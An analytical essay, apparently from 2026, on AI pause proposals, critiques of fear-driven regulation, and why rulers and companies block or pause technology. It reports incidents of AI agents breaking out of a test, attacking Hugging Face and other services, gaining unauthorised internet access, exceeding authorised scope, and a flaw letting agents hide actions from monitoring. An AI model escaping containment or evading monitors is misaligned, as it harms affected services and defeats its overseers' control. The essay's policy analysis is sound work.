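Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that when Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company can gain from a slowdown that preserves everyone's position. This objection is strong against pacing by private agreement but weaker against the November proposal, which takes control of the thresholds away from the companies.

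Companies can deliver less than they voluntarily promise, as the evaluators have already shown. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes what the companies have done but says they have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. He also questions Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find that out. In effect, Anthropic has promised a conditional pause without a published test, and it would judge for itself whether the condition had been met.

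### Being safe and looking safe

Some supporters of conditional pauses don't want a mass campaign for them. They expect a campaign to reduce the demand to a slogan like "pause AI", because a threshold with a required safeguard is too complicated for a placard. They also expect companies under public pressure to focus on reassuring the public. Because the best alignment work is technical and hard to explain, a company might shift resources from safety research to compliance and publicity. Similarly, if the public turned against one well-known training method, a legislature might burden that method and push companies towards a more dangerous one. On this view, people who want conditional pauses should persuade laboratories and officials directly.

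There is some evidence that companies game safety rules. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, California's frontier AI law, but works from a separate policy. He doubts that anyone could design a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. But it isn't clear that less public pressure would help, since a company that games a legally required report would have even less reason to write an honest one if nobody were watching.

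Campaigners reply that, without pressure, companies rewrite their triggers as soon as following them hurts their business. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, is the obvious test of this claim. It ties stronger safeguards to more capable models, and it once included a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. A new version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

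The old pledge depended on how dangerous the model was and whether the safeguards were ready. The new condition also depends on how close competitors are, so it is least likely to stop Anthropic in a tight race, when the company is under the most pressure to cut corners. According to WPXI, Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Depending on what counts as a significant lead, Anthropic might seldom have to pause.

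This is clear evidence that a company can remove a voluntary trigger. It also counts against relying on quiet persuasion, because the pledge was what persuasion inside the laboratories was supposed to achieve, and it lasted about two and a half years at a company whose founders took the danger seriously.

It is harder to say whether public pressure would have saved the pledge. The dates fit the campaigners' account. Anthropic dropped the pledge before the alarms of spring and summer, and afterwards it accepted outside evaluators and delayed a model. But by September it had also moved ahead in the market, and the February policy is based on the assumption that a company with a lead can more easily wait. Either fear or commercial strength could explain what Anthropic did, and one company's behaviour in one year isn't enough evidence to separate their effects. Diario TI adds that Amodei calls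 the new measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could withdraw them as it withdrew the pledge.

The two arguments are easier to reconcile if campaigners pressure legislators instead of targeting companies' reputations. A company cannot repeal a trigger written into law when a competitor catches up, although it can lobby for weaker thresholds. The public would still have to care enough to defend a technical rule for years, and most people's reasons for disliking AI have little to do with thresholds.

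### A coalition with different grievances

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that campaigners should start from concerns other than extinction. In March 2026, a march against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that jobs, surveillance, children and data centers will bring hundreds of people to a protest, and that conversations about extinction will not. He traces all four issues to a small group of investors and executives who answer to nobody. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but is willing to use other issues as "side roads" to that topic.

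The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a popular movement will lose its focus on extinction. Popular bills, such as a moratorium on data centers, may do little about superintelligence. He also thinks that the field's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that whoever has organised will shape the result. Transformer adds that in a 2025 Seismic poll, every demographic group already ranked extinction last among its concerns about AI.

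That poll makes being crowded out less of a worry, since a cause at the bottom of the list has little popularity to lose. It doesn't resolve the worry about credibility. Legislators may listen to a few respected scientists on a subject voters rank last, but they may stop listening if the scientists seem like one faction of an angry movement. Leicht and McCoy disagree partly about whether private access was working. Anthropic's lost pledge supports McCoy, while the state laws whose authors wrote in September suggest that a legislature can act before preventing extinction becomes a popular cause.

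A coalition whose members fear AI for different reasons can probably agree on rules about information. Incident reports, audits and protected access for evaluators help both a union and a scientist who fears extinction, provided the audits cover what each of them worries about. Its members would find it harder to agree on what should trigger a conditional rule, because no laboratory test can show that a model will put clerks out of work or raise electricity bills. According to Diario TI, the mandatory tests in Amodei's plan would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security.

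The members would therefore have to trade support. Unions could back a capability threshold in return for labour protections, and legislatures routinely pass such packages. But opponents can break up a package by offering one member what it wants and dropping the rest. A company that can tolerate child-safety rules might readily accept them if the threshold were removed.

The members' interests already diverge over preemption, in which a federal law stops states from making their own. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. thezvi would keep states free to regulate frontier AI but is open to preemption on content labelling, deepfakes and child safety. That concession would matter little to someone worried about extinction, but a parent who joined because of a deepfake would lose the law she wanted.

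## The case against building policy on fear

Campaigners for a pause and for conditional rules both count on fear to get a law passed. Their critics object for several independent reasons. One critic may think people are right to fear AI but expect a pause to last far too long, while another may trust regulators but think that fear directs them to the wrong risks.

### Fear as a guide to risk

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued for decades that fear leads governments to make bad policy. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he criticizes the principle that whoever creates a possible danger must prove it safe, and that governments should regulate it even if nobody can show that serious harm is likely. The Statement on Superintelligence follows much the same logic. Sunstein objects that the principle, taken strictly, forbids every option, because regulating a risk creates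 other risks and so does leaving it alone. For example, a regulator that holds back a new drug protects some patients from side effects but leaves others without treatment.

Sunstein argues that people still find the precautionary principle helpful because they see only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and they trust nature more than human inventions. Dangers that come easily to mind worry them most, which is why air travel gets more attention than heat waves. They picture the worst outcome and ignore how probable it is, and they overlook the side effects of regulation. In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein adds that politicians and interest groups exploit these habits.

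This could happen with AI. People who follow the news can picture the Hugging Face attack more easily than a patient who would die in 2035 because a pause delayed a cure. Zeckhauser and Sunstein find that people who face a frightening but very unlikely danger often overestimate how much preventive measures will help. A legislature that made this mistake might enact a pause that did little for safety and consider the problem solved.

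But many informed people don't think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. Amodei puts the chance at 10% to 25%, and neglect of probability can't explain fear of a danger that likely. A critic has to show that such estimates are too high, which psychology alone can't do, since a frightened person may still be right. Sunstein himself accepts that a small chance of disaster can justify heavy spending. A hostile review, America Magazine's *Laws of Fear*, notes that his book even proposes an anti-catastrophe principle. Demands for more evidence can also mislead. Casper and colleagues point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used them to delay regulation.

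Sunstein discusses AI directly in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), which asks what regulators should do when they can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Sometimes they can decide without probabilities. For example, if a technology would cost society $500 million and bring benefits of at least $600 million, a ban is a mistake whatever the odds. Regulators can't settle the question this way when extinction is a possible cost and the possible benefits run to trillions of dollars.

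Regulators might then choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. Sunstein illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone following maximin would choose B. But the philosopher John Rawls, whose work Gardiner draws on, thought the rule made most sense when the chooser cares little about the extra gains he gives up. In Gardiner's example he gives up $50, while with AI he might give up cures for most diseases. Sunstein warns against using maximin when avoiding the worst case would also rule out "miracles". The rule therefore supports a pause mainly for people who can do without those gains or who expect to get them later anyway.

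Precaution can take a weaker form. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, finds that weak versions of precaution and of its usual rival, a presumption in favour of innovation, can guide AI policy together, as long as regulators consider both the benefits lost by blocking something good and the harm done by allowing something bad.

### Restrictions that outlast their reasons

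Even when the feared danger is real, the resulting law may outlast it. Governments tend to extend or tighten restrictions more readily than they lift them, a pattern known as the regulatory ratchet.

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett described three ways in which an AI pause could become indefinite. A government could write an open-ended ban into law from the start, as many have done for human cloning. It could keep extending a pause it had meant to be short, as Germany did when its three-month moratorium on nuclear energy in 2011 became a full phase-out. Or it could allow development in name while setting requirements that hardly anyone can meet. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

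He thought governments would extend an AI pause almost by default, because no developer can prove that an AI isn't hiding its intentions. People who want to protect their jobs would also support an extension, whatever they thought about extinction.

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* (2026) that the word "pause" is misleading because it suggests that researchers will soon learn to control AI, and he sees little sign of that. He also expects the rules to spread as AI gets cheaper. By his estimate, the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year over the last four years, give or take a factor of three. At that rate, work that costs $1 million now will cost $1,000 in three years. Even if the cost fell only threefold a year, it would be about $37,000. A regulator that capped AI capability at a fixed level would start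 with a few companies and soon have to cover thousands of organisations. Since no clear line separates AI from other software, Hanson fears that the regulator could end up supervising most computing.

The regulator could instead raise the limit over time so that it covers only the most capable systems. Hanson answers that if the rules held the leaders back, more and more developers would catch up and come under the rules too.

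But his rate of decline comes from a period without a pause, when costs fell partly because companies kept training better models. A pause would stop much of that work, so costs should fall more slowly, although better chips and more efficient methods would still lower them.

The history of moratoriums is also more mixed than the ratchet suggests. Some of Barnett's examples ended quickly, such as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. These count somewhat against a claim in Hanson's other post, *This Time Is Always Different* (2026), that no committee has ever held back a big change until it seemed good and then let it through. Hanson could fairly answer that the scientists behind the 1974 moratorium stopped a narrow line of research, a much smaller matter than AI.

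Some of the pressure would be to end restrictions sooner. AI companies would have enormous sums at stake in ending a pause, and the industry already spends heavily on elections. Restrictions can also loosen over time, as Anthropic's pledge to pause did under competition. Legislators could make the law expire unless they voted to renew it. That would help, but Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium also had an end date, and the reactors it shut down never restarted.

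Some advocates would say they want the restrictions to last. Anyone who expects superintelligence to kill everybody will see an automatic expiry date as a flaw in the law.

### Is AI an exception?

Pause advocates often accept the general case against blocking new technology. *We're Not Ready*, an essay sympathetic to a pause, starts from the view that scientific progress is good and that worries about it tend to be overblown. The essay calls AI "a big exception" because it could change the world with unprecedented speed.

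Hanson thinks people have too often said that a new change is unlike earlier ones. He writes that most big changes of the last few centuries were unprecedented in some way, and that the people who feared them had usually welcomed earlier changes. He adds that regions where they blocked a change did badly on average. He wants concrete reasons to expect AI to be unusually bad before he treats it differently.

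His evidence comes from regions that blocked a technology while others went ahead. As one of his readers pointed out, a global pause would leave nobody outside it to show what the world was missing. No region would fall behind its neighbours, so each year of a global pause might do less harm than the regional record implies. But those regions could see their mistake and copy their neighbours. Without that option, a mistaken global pause could last longer.

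The record may be biased as well. Another reader suggested that opponents of a change usually win when they are right. If so, the changes that went ahead look good partly because people stopped the bad ones. The record also can't include a technology that killed everyone, because no one would be left to consult it.

Hanson's demand for concrete reasons is still fair, and it is now easier to meet. He writes that regulation works best when it responds to specific examples of things going wrong. The Hugging Face attack is a specific example of agents escaping their developer's control, although it came nowhere near a takeover. By his standard, rules about testing such agents have a stronger basis than a ban on a system nobody has built. He adds that regulation works badly when technology is changing quickly, which is a reason against both the testing rules and the ban.

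### Policing a pause

The longer a pause lasts, the more people governments may have to watch. Barnett compares the problem to tax havens. Governments have a strong shared interest in stopping them and have failed, even though a country gains far less from being a tax haven than it might from advanced AI.

Barnett estimated that somebody could eventually train a human-level system with about 10^24 arithmetic operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. Inspectors who visited only large data centers would then miss the training. Governments would also have to stop researchers from sharing more efficient methods, and people ordinarily consider such sharing free speech. He concluded, with some uncertainty, that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. Hanson thinks that even a modest regime would in effect need a world government, because countries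 have so far let global regulators scold them but not force them to comply.

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose doubts that governments could ever agree on a global pause. If they did, she thinks enforcing it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. She later put that risk at roughly 30% to 40% if a global pause worked, compared with a 1% to 2% risk from a failure to align AI.

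The midpoints of her two ranges are 35% for permanent tyranny under a pause and 1.5% for extinction from AI. With those figures, even a pause that removed all the AI risk would be worthwhile only if extinction were more than 23 times as bad as permanent tyranny. If the AI risk is 20%, extinction has to be only 1.75 times as bad. Her conclusion therefore depends heavily on both estimates, and the tyranny estimate is difficult to assess without knowing what kind of pause she has in mind. When one critic asked whether she meant a world body with military powers or a standard treaty with inspections, she replied that she allowed for an ordinary treaty but thought global government would very likely be necessary.

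A short pause probably wouldn't require mass surveillance or a world government. In 2026 only a few companies train frontier models, and they need very large data centers to do it. Inspectors could monitor those sites for two years without looking into anyone's home. Governments have kept nuclear weapons to about ten countries without creating a world government, though the comparison weakens over time because bomb materials have stayed scarce while computation keeps getting cheaper. One reader of Barnett's essay argued that people and states would give up a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. This seems right, at least for democracies, and it makes a pause more likely to fail than to lead to tyranny.

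Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, discussed AI and biological weapons with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. He said that making sure nobody could misuse an open model would cause "massive government intrusion into private life". He would instead accept several imperfect barriers, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks and making vaccines faster. This is sensible for a pathogen, since a later barrier can catch what an earlier one missed, but people who fear superintelligence don't believe there would be a later barrier.

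### What delay costs

Even a pause that governments could enforce without oppression would postpone the benefits of AI. Barnett cites economic models in which AI makes people several orders of magnitude richer, and he expects it to speed up cures for disease and ageing.

A rough calculation shows how much a one-year pause would have to reduce the risk of extinction to justify the delay. About 60 million people die each year, out of a little over 8 billion. A very generous assumption is that advanced AI would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived. Counting only people now alive, the pause would then be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, a reduction of less than 0.1 points would be enough. Anyone who puts the risk at 10% or more, and agrees with Amodei that an extra year or two of good work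 could greatly reduce it, should be willing to accept a one-year pause.

Belrose doubts that a pause would make AI any safer. Researchers learn to align AI by testing a method on a real system, finding out what went wrong and trying again. A pause in 2023 would have left them with only GPT-4 to test on, and she thought people could already align it pretty well. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, and she thinks their theoretical work from those years achieved very little. Hanson similarly doubts that people can learn to control powerful AI while preventing it from existing.

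Amodei agrees that 2023 was too early to pause, but researchers who paused now could study agents that already misbehave. *AI Pause*, an essay in favour of pausing as soon as possible, questions whether campaigners should wait for the most advanced AI to help with the research.

Belrose's optimism about alignment has held up less well. She argued that gradient descent, the method developers use to adjust a model during training, would almost surely make the model less likely to have a secret plan to kill its user. Training did not stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face from breaking out of a test, though they had no such plan and were running under reduced safeguards.

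She also warns that capabilities could jump after a pause because chips would have kept improving, which is known as hardware overhang. Scott Alexander's overview of the 2023 debate, *Pause For Thought*, gives this as one reason so few people really wanted a six-month pause. The problem grows with the length of the pause. At the rate Belrose cites, chip performance for the same price doubles every two and a half years, so it would be about 15% higher after six months, 74% higher after two years and 16 times as high after ten. Overhang is therefore a serious objection to a long training pause that lets chips keep improving, but a fairly weak one to a six-month pause.

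Most of the other harms on her list would follow if only some countries paused. The least cautious researchers would work for laboratories elsewhere, illegal laboratories would appear, and governments outside the pause would invest more in the hope of overtaking the rest.

Some of the danger comes from haste, and a pause would reduce that part even if researchers discovered nothing new. One of Hanson's readers guessed that nearly half the risk of an unregulated race comes from foolish mistakes that companies could avoid by thinking harder about the safety methods they already have. The reader answered the objection that this would justify regulating anything by saying that it applied to products whose designers say the products have a significant chance of conquering us. OpenAI's failure to act on several warnings before the Hugging Face attack is the kind of mistake the reader meant, since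 the company didn't need a more advanced model to learn from those warnings.

### Rules written too early

Ball puts the probability of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90%, yet he opposes most early regulation of it. He told Wiblin that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early rules can lock society into arrangements that are hard to change later.

Ball uses open models as an example. He worries about an AI company becoming so large, perhaps worth $50 trillion, that nobody else has much power. Open models could prevent this by spreading the technology widely, but a law aimed at rogue AI might eliminate them. He also concedes that open models may turn out to be terrible, and he argues that nobody knows enough yet to write the law.

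Lawmakers also have to guess how the technology will develop. Future systems might learn from experience by processing much more text at once, or by constantly updating their own weights, and Ball thinks these approaches would need completely different rules. He expects limits based on the computing power used in training to become outdated, and would rather choose which companies to regulate by how much they spend on research and development.

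He also worries that interest groups would use a central AI regulator to protect jobs from AI. He sees this happening already in laws that block AI mental health services. This is a problem for a coalition whose members have different grievances. People who fear extinction could win a powerful agency, only for it to spend its time on disputes about screenwriters' jobs.

Ball does support some early rules. He argues that transparency requirements and whistleblower protections would help in almost any future, and that biosecurity and cybersecurity have specific technical solutions. He opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 AI bill, but new models that reason step by step changed his mind, and about a year later, in 2025, he supported its successor, SB 53.

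Waiting creates path dependency too, because a company worth $50 trillion could probably defeat any law it disliked. The concentration of power that Ball fears could therefore prevent the later, better-informed regulation he wants. He also relies on companies to hold back the worst systems. In a debate with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (published by Shapira as *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*), Ball said he didn't think OpenAI or its rivals would release a model that seemed likely to threaten the American government. He may well be right about releases, but OpenAI lost control of its agents during a test, before any decision about release.

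### Facts and values

Many of these disagreements are about facts. According to Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson put the probability that a fast AI takeoff ends the world below 1%. Belrose's figure for failed alignment is 1% to 2%, while *We're Not Ready* puts the chance of a world run by misaligned AI above 10% if developers build advanced AI soon on the present path. These estimates concern slightly different events, but a critic who moved from 1% to 20% would have to rethink much of the case against a pause. Whether governments can enforce a pause is also a factual question, which depends on how much it costs to train a dangerous model and how easily inspectors could detect the training.

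Hanson also disagrees with most pause advocates about what is worth protecting, and no experiment could settle that disagreement. He regards AIs as humanity's descendants because developers make them from human writing. He thinks people should indulge AIs as they do other descendants, and should expect AIs to disagree with humans and win conflicts with them. He considers killing bad and thinks the chance that AIs will soon kill all humans is low, but he highly values a successful AI civilisation, even one with no humans.

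Suppose someone values an AI civilisation without humans 80% as highly as one that includes them. For that person, a 20% risk of AI replacing humans is as bad as a 4% risk of losing everything. Someone who gives the AI civilisation no value would treat the same risk as a 20% risk of losing everything. These two people could vote differently on a pause even if they agreed on every probability.

People also differ over how much future generations matter. If only people now alive count, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 16 months, even on the generous assumption that AI would end all deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that the same reduction could justify a delay of more than ten million years.

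Hanson's warnings about regulators don't depend on his view of AI descendants. Even a legislator who would never accept a world without humans must decide who can end a pause and what limits to place on its inspectors' powers.

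## Whether people in power will act on a fear of losing it

People in power have to pass any law that restrains AI and then keep it in force. Campaigners hope that self-interest will help, because leaders who see that advanced AI could take away their power should want to stop it. Rulers have blocked useful technologies for this reason before, but only under certain conditions, and it isn't clear that those conditions hold for today's leaders.

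### Economic losers and political losers

People can lose income or power because of a new technology. *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the people who stop useful technologies are mainly those who fear losing power.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that powerful groups block a new technology when it threatens their hold on power. They give two reasons to doubt the common explanation, which blames people who stand to lose money. First, people who lost only money rarely stopped a major change. The Luddites, skilled weavers whom machines had put out of work, famously failed. Second, a group strong enough to ban a machine could probably let it in and tax the profits, which would leave the group richer, so it has a reason to ban the machine only if the machine would weaken its power. In that case, the group can't rely on a promise of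 compensation, because nobody has to keep the promise once the group has lost power.

On this theory, a clerk who expects AI to take her job is in the Luddites' position. Her fear changes policy only if it influences someone with power, for example through an election. A head of government who expects to lose power to a machine, or to the company that owns it, has the motive and the means to block the technology.

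### When a ruler blocks

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2002, revised for publication in 2006) models this choice more fully. In each period a ruler decides whether to adopt a technology that would raise everyone's income. The citizens then find out how costly it would be to replace him and decide whether to keep him. Any new ruler would adopt the technology at once, so a ruler who refuses it gives citizens a reason to remove him, since they want higher incomes.

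But the ruler also has an incumbency advantage: he is hard to replace because he is already in charge. He may know which regions are likely to rebel and keep his soldiers there. A new technology can erode this advantage by enriching his rivals or causing unrest in places he didn't expect. He therefore weighs a higher income from the technology against a greater chance of losing power.

In the model, the technology multiplies income by *α*. The ruler's incumbency advantage is *μ* if he adopts the technology and *γμ* if he refuses it, where *γ* is at least 1. His chance of keeping power is ½ + *μ* if he adopts and ½ + *γμ* − (*α* − 1) if he refuses, both limited to between 0 and 1. He refuses when his chance of keeping power by refusing is more than *α* times his chance by adopting. The table applies this rule to a technology that raises income by 10%, with *γ* set at 3.

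| Incumbency advantage (*μ*) | Keeps power if he adopts | Keeps power if he refuses | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | Adopts |
| 0.2 | 70% | 100% | Refuses |
| 0.45 | 95% | 100% | Adopts |

A ruler with no advantage adopts the technology because citizens are more likely to remove him if he doesn't. With an advantage of 0.45, he is nearly safe either way, so he adopts it for the extra income. At 0.2, he blocks it, because refusing makes him completely safe while adopting leaves him a 30% chance of losing power, and 10% more income isn't worth that risk. Rulers therefore block a technology only when they face limited competition and could still lose power. Acemoglu and Robinson add that a ruler is more likely to block if holding office brings him other income, such as profits from land.

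In this model, the technology always benefits society by raising total output, so a ruler who blocks it to protect himself makes his country poorer. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone would think a ruler who blocked it for the same selfish reason was helping the public.

### Railways and landed elites

Acemoglu and Robinson's main historical argument is that landed elites in Russia and Austria-Hungary held back industry because they thought it threatened their rule. They introduce it with railway lengths from 1850, when the United States had 14,518 km, Britain 9,797 km and Germany 5,856 km, while the Habsburg Empire had 1,357 km and Russia 501 km.

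Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to allow a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". A finance minister of Tsar Nicholas I complained that railways encouraged "frequent and useless travel". Officials in both empires feared that factories would gather revolutionary workers in the cities. Landowners also had much to lose, since they drew large incomes from peasants who still owed them feudal labour.

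British landowners lost money from industrialisation too, as rents and land prices fell from the 1870s. But the House of Lords protected their political position into the twentieth century, and they gave up power slowly. In Germany the landed aristocracy allied with the industrialists and won tariffs on imported food. Acemoglu and Robinson regard both landed groups as secure enough to tolerate industry. In the United States, which the 2002 version of their paper treats as a separate case, politicians competed hard for votes, and federal and state governments subsidised railways heavily.

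Foreign threats led some rulers to accept industrialisation despite the risk to their power. Russia's defeat in the Crimean War convinced Alexander II that a backward country was an easy target, and he began building railways on a large scale and freed the serfs. Japan's rulers had severely restricted foreign trade until European and American pressure, including the arrival of an American fleet in 1853, persuaded them to industrialise. In the model, a country that refuses a technology becomes more vulnerable to invasion, so refusing no longer keeps its ruler safe. The Russian elite went ahead because falling behind looked more dangerous, though industrialisation did bring the unrest they had feared, first in the cities and then in the revolution of 1905.

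Japan also shows that a ruler can do more than accept or reject a technology. Its new government took away the powers of the great lords and left much of industry to a few wealthy families with close ties to the state. *Nobel Lecture* (Acemoglu, 2025) sets out a framework in which a society can choose between technologies as well as divide the gains from the one it has. A government that fears AI could likewise look for a form of AI it can control.

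Rulers don't decide alone. Sultan Selim III tried to modernise the Ottoman army and economy from 1792, partly because foreign enemies threatened the empire. Judges, soldiers and landowners who saw his reforms as a threat joined forces and deposed him in 1807. A president who wanted to stop AI could similarly meet resistance from generals and companies that expected to gain from it.

Acemoglu and Robinson call their readings of history "necessarily speculative" and ask for proper statistical tests. The German case is especially difficult for their theory. They say the landed elite became secure only after 1850 and had opposed much industrial development before then, yet by 1850 Germany already had more than four times as much railway as the Habsburg Empire. The theory convincingly explains why some rulers blocked industry, but it is less useful for predicting which rulers will block the next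 technology, because nobody has a good way to measure in advance how secure their hold on power is.

### A simplified example

This example is much simpler than the published model and uses invented numbers. A ruler gains 100 from staying in power without a technology, 150 from staying in power with it, and nothing if he loses power. If he blocks the technology, he has a 5% chance of losing power, so blocking is worth 95 to him on average. If he adopts it, his chance of losing power is *p*, and adopting is worth 150 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is about 37%. He therefore blocks the technology only if he thinks adopting it would raise his chance of losing power from 5% to more than 37%.

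Suppose that a foreign rival already has the technology and is pulling ahead, so that blocking it carries a 40% risk of losing power. Blocking is then worth only 60, and the threshold rises to 60%. A ruler who thought the technology had a 50% chance of removing him from power would block it in the first case and build it in the second.

Larger promised gains have the same effect. If the technology would bring him 1,000 instead of 150, and he has no foreign rival, he blocks it only if the risk is above about 90%.

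### How AI differs from a railway

Railways and factories shifted power to other people in the same country, so a tsar could keep those people weak by keeping the technology out. But a superintelligence could replace a ruler even if another country built it. Suppose that one built anywhere would give him a 50% chance of losing power, and that his expected payoff is 75 if everyone builds it and 95 if an enforceable ban stops everyone. If he alone refuses to build it, he still bears the risk and his expected payoff is only 50. Fear of losing power therefore gives him a reason to sign a treaty, but he will keep building until a treaty is in place.

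The people who run AI companies are more like nineteenth-century industrialists than like the tsar. Their technology is making them more powerful, and in Acemoglu and Robinson's model newcomers always adopt new technology. They could lose their position to the AI itself, but they will fear that only if they doubt they can control it. An executive who is confident of controlling a superintelligence has strong selfish reasons to build one.

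Some rulers may also expect AI to make them safer, because a government that could replace soldiers and officials with obedient machines would depend less on people who might turn against it. In the model, no ruler blocks a technology that makes him harder to replace. A leader could badly want obedient AI even if he also fears AI that disobeys him.

Elected politicians may leave office before AI could threaten their power. The Constitution bars Donald Trump from a third term, so a system that became uncontrollable in 2032 couldn't take the presidency from him. He might still fear for his life, his family or his country, as anyone might. American politicians also face strong competition, which in the model pushes them to adopt new technology because voters want the income. If voters came to fear AI, the same competition would push politicians to restrict it. In a democracy, public fear may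 therefore matter more than a leader's fear of losing power.

When Francis I of Austria worried about revolution, one had recently overthrown the French monarchy. No government has yet lost power to an AI, so today's leaders have to imagine such a loss.

### Why the companies paused

Several motives can make a company pause. Leaders who fear losing power to a machine would probably keep holding back after fixing the immediate fault, and would want their competitors to stop too. Leaders who fear lawsuits would probably fix whatever could hurt outsiders and then resume work. Those worried about reputation would probably prefer visible restraint, while rivalry keeps any pause short. One decision can fit several of these motives, but what stopped, what continued and when work resumed can help tell them apart.

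OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's first pause, in the summer. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards, on the newest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. The company said it paused because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might be capable of extremely damaging cyberattacks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company continued its other research and its work on products for customers.

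Much of this fits a company worried about liability. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face and four other services, any of which might seek compensation. Many of the new controls were meant to keep agents off the internet and out of other people's systems, and the controls left the products that earned money largely unaffected.

Liability is a weaker explanation for the hold on the largest run. Before going ahead, OpenAI wanted more evidence that the model would behave as intended, which it didn't need just to close a security hole. The measures were also expensive. OpenAI refers to "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run it. A company that cared only about its image could have chosen cheaper measures. Fear of losing control of its models probably explains the hold best.

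Reputation may have played some part. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the announcement came as OpenAI and other laboratories faced more scrutiny. However, the company says it restricted its research models immediately after the attack. Senator Josh Hawley told Altman only in September that a Senate subcommittee was investigating, so the inquiry can't have caused the summer pause, although OpenAI may have expected something like it.

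The new controls did not prevent another incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

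Both of OpenAI's pauses ended, or were due to end, once the company itself judged its safeguards sufficient. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which gives it a strong legal reason to keep those agents contained. Francis I kept railways out because he didn't want his country to have them, whereas OpenAI paused so that it could go on building more capable models. The pauses show that executives will make real sacrifices to avoid an accident, but they are poor evidence that executives will give up a technology to protect their own power.

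OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Concerns about liability and reputation are enough to explain this decision, because customers would have been running an agent that might do things they had not allowed. Shelving a release is also a smaller sacrifice than stopping training, because the company can keep studying the model.

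Anthropic's training delay in November is harder to explain by liability alone. If the company was three months ahead of its nearest competitor, a six-week delay would use up nearly half that lead. Amodei announced his proposals for binding law around the same time, and the delay made his request more believable. That benefits the company's reputation, but it could also help bring about an agreement, because a delay that sets a company back is better evidence of fear than an essay.

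### Leaders who refuse to slow down

Mark Zuckerberg did not join the other executives who backed a slower pace in September 2026. ETV Bharat reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns. Rivalry is a plausible explanation, since a company trying to catch up loses more from a general slowdown than the leader does. He may also sincerely believe that each company can judge when to delay. Meta's delay is consistent with either explanation, but it suggests that he takes some of the dangers seriously and that his refusal isn't simply due to a lack of fear.

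Trump gave two reasons for rejecting restraint. He called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Someone who believes that sees no threat to his power from AI itself, so the replacement effect gives him no reason to act. Trump has also treated AI as a contest that the United States must not lose, and in late September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News and the Associated Press reported.

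Rivalry would be enough to make the president refuse even if he were afraid. In the simplified example, a foreign lead raised the threshold for blocking from 37% to 60%. House Speaker Mike Johnson also cites rivalry in The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, warning that if Congress rushed into regulation "we will lose the race to China". A frightening demonstration might change the president's mind if disbelief is the main obstacle, but it would achieve little without some assurance about China if the main obstacle is rivalry.

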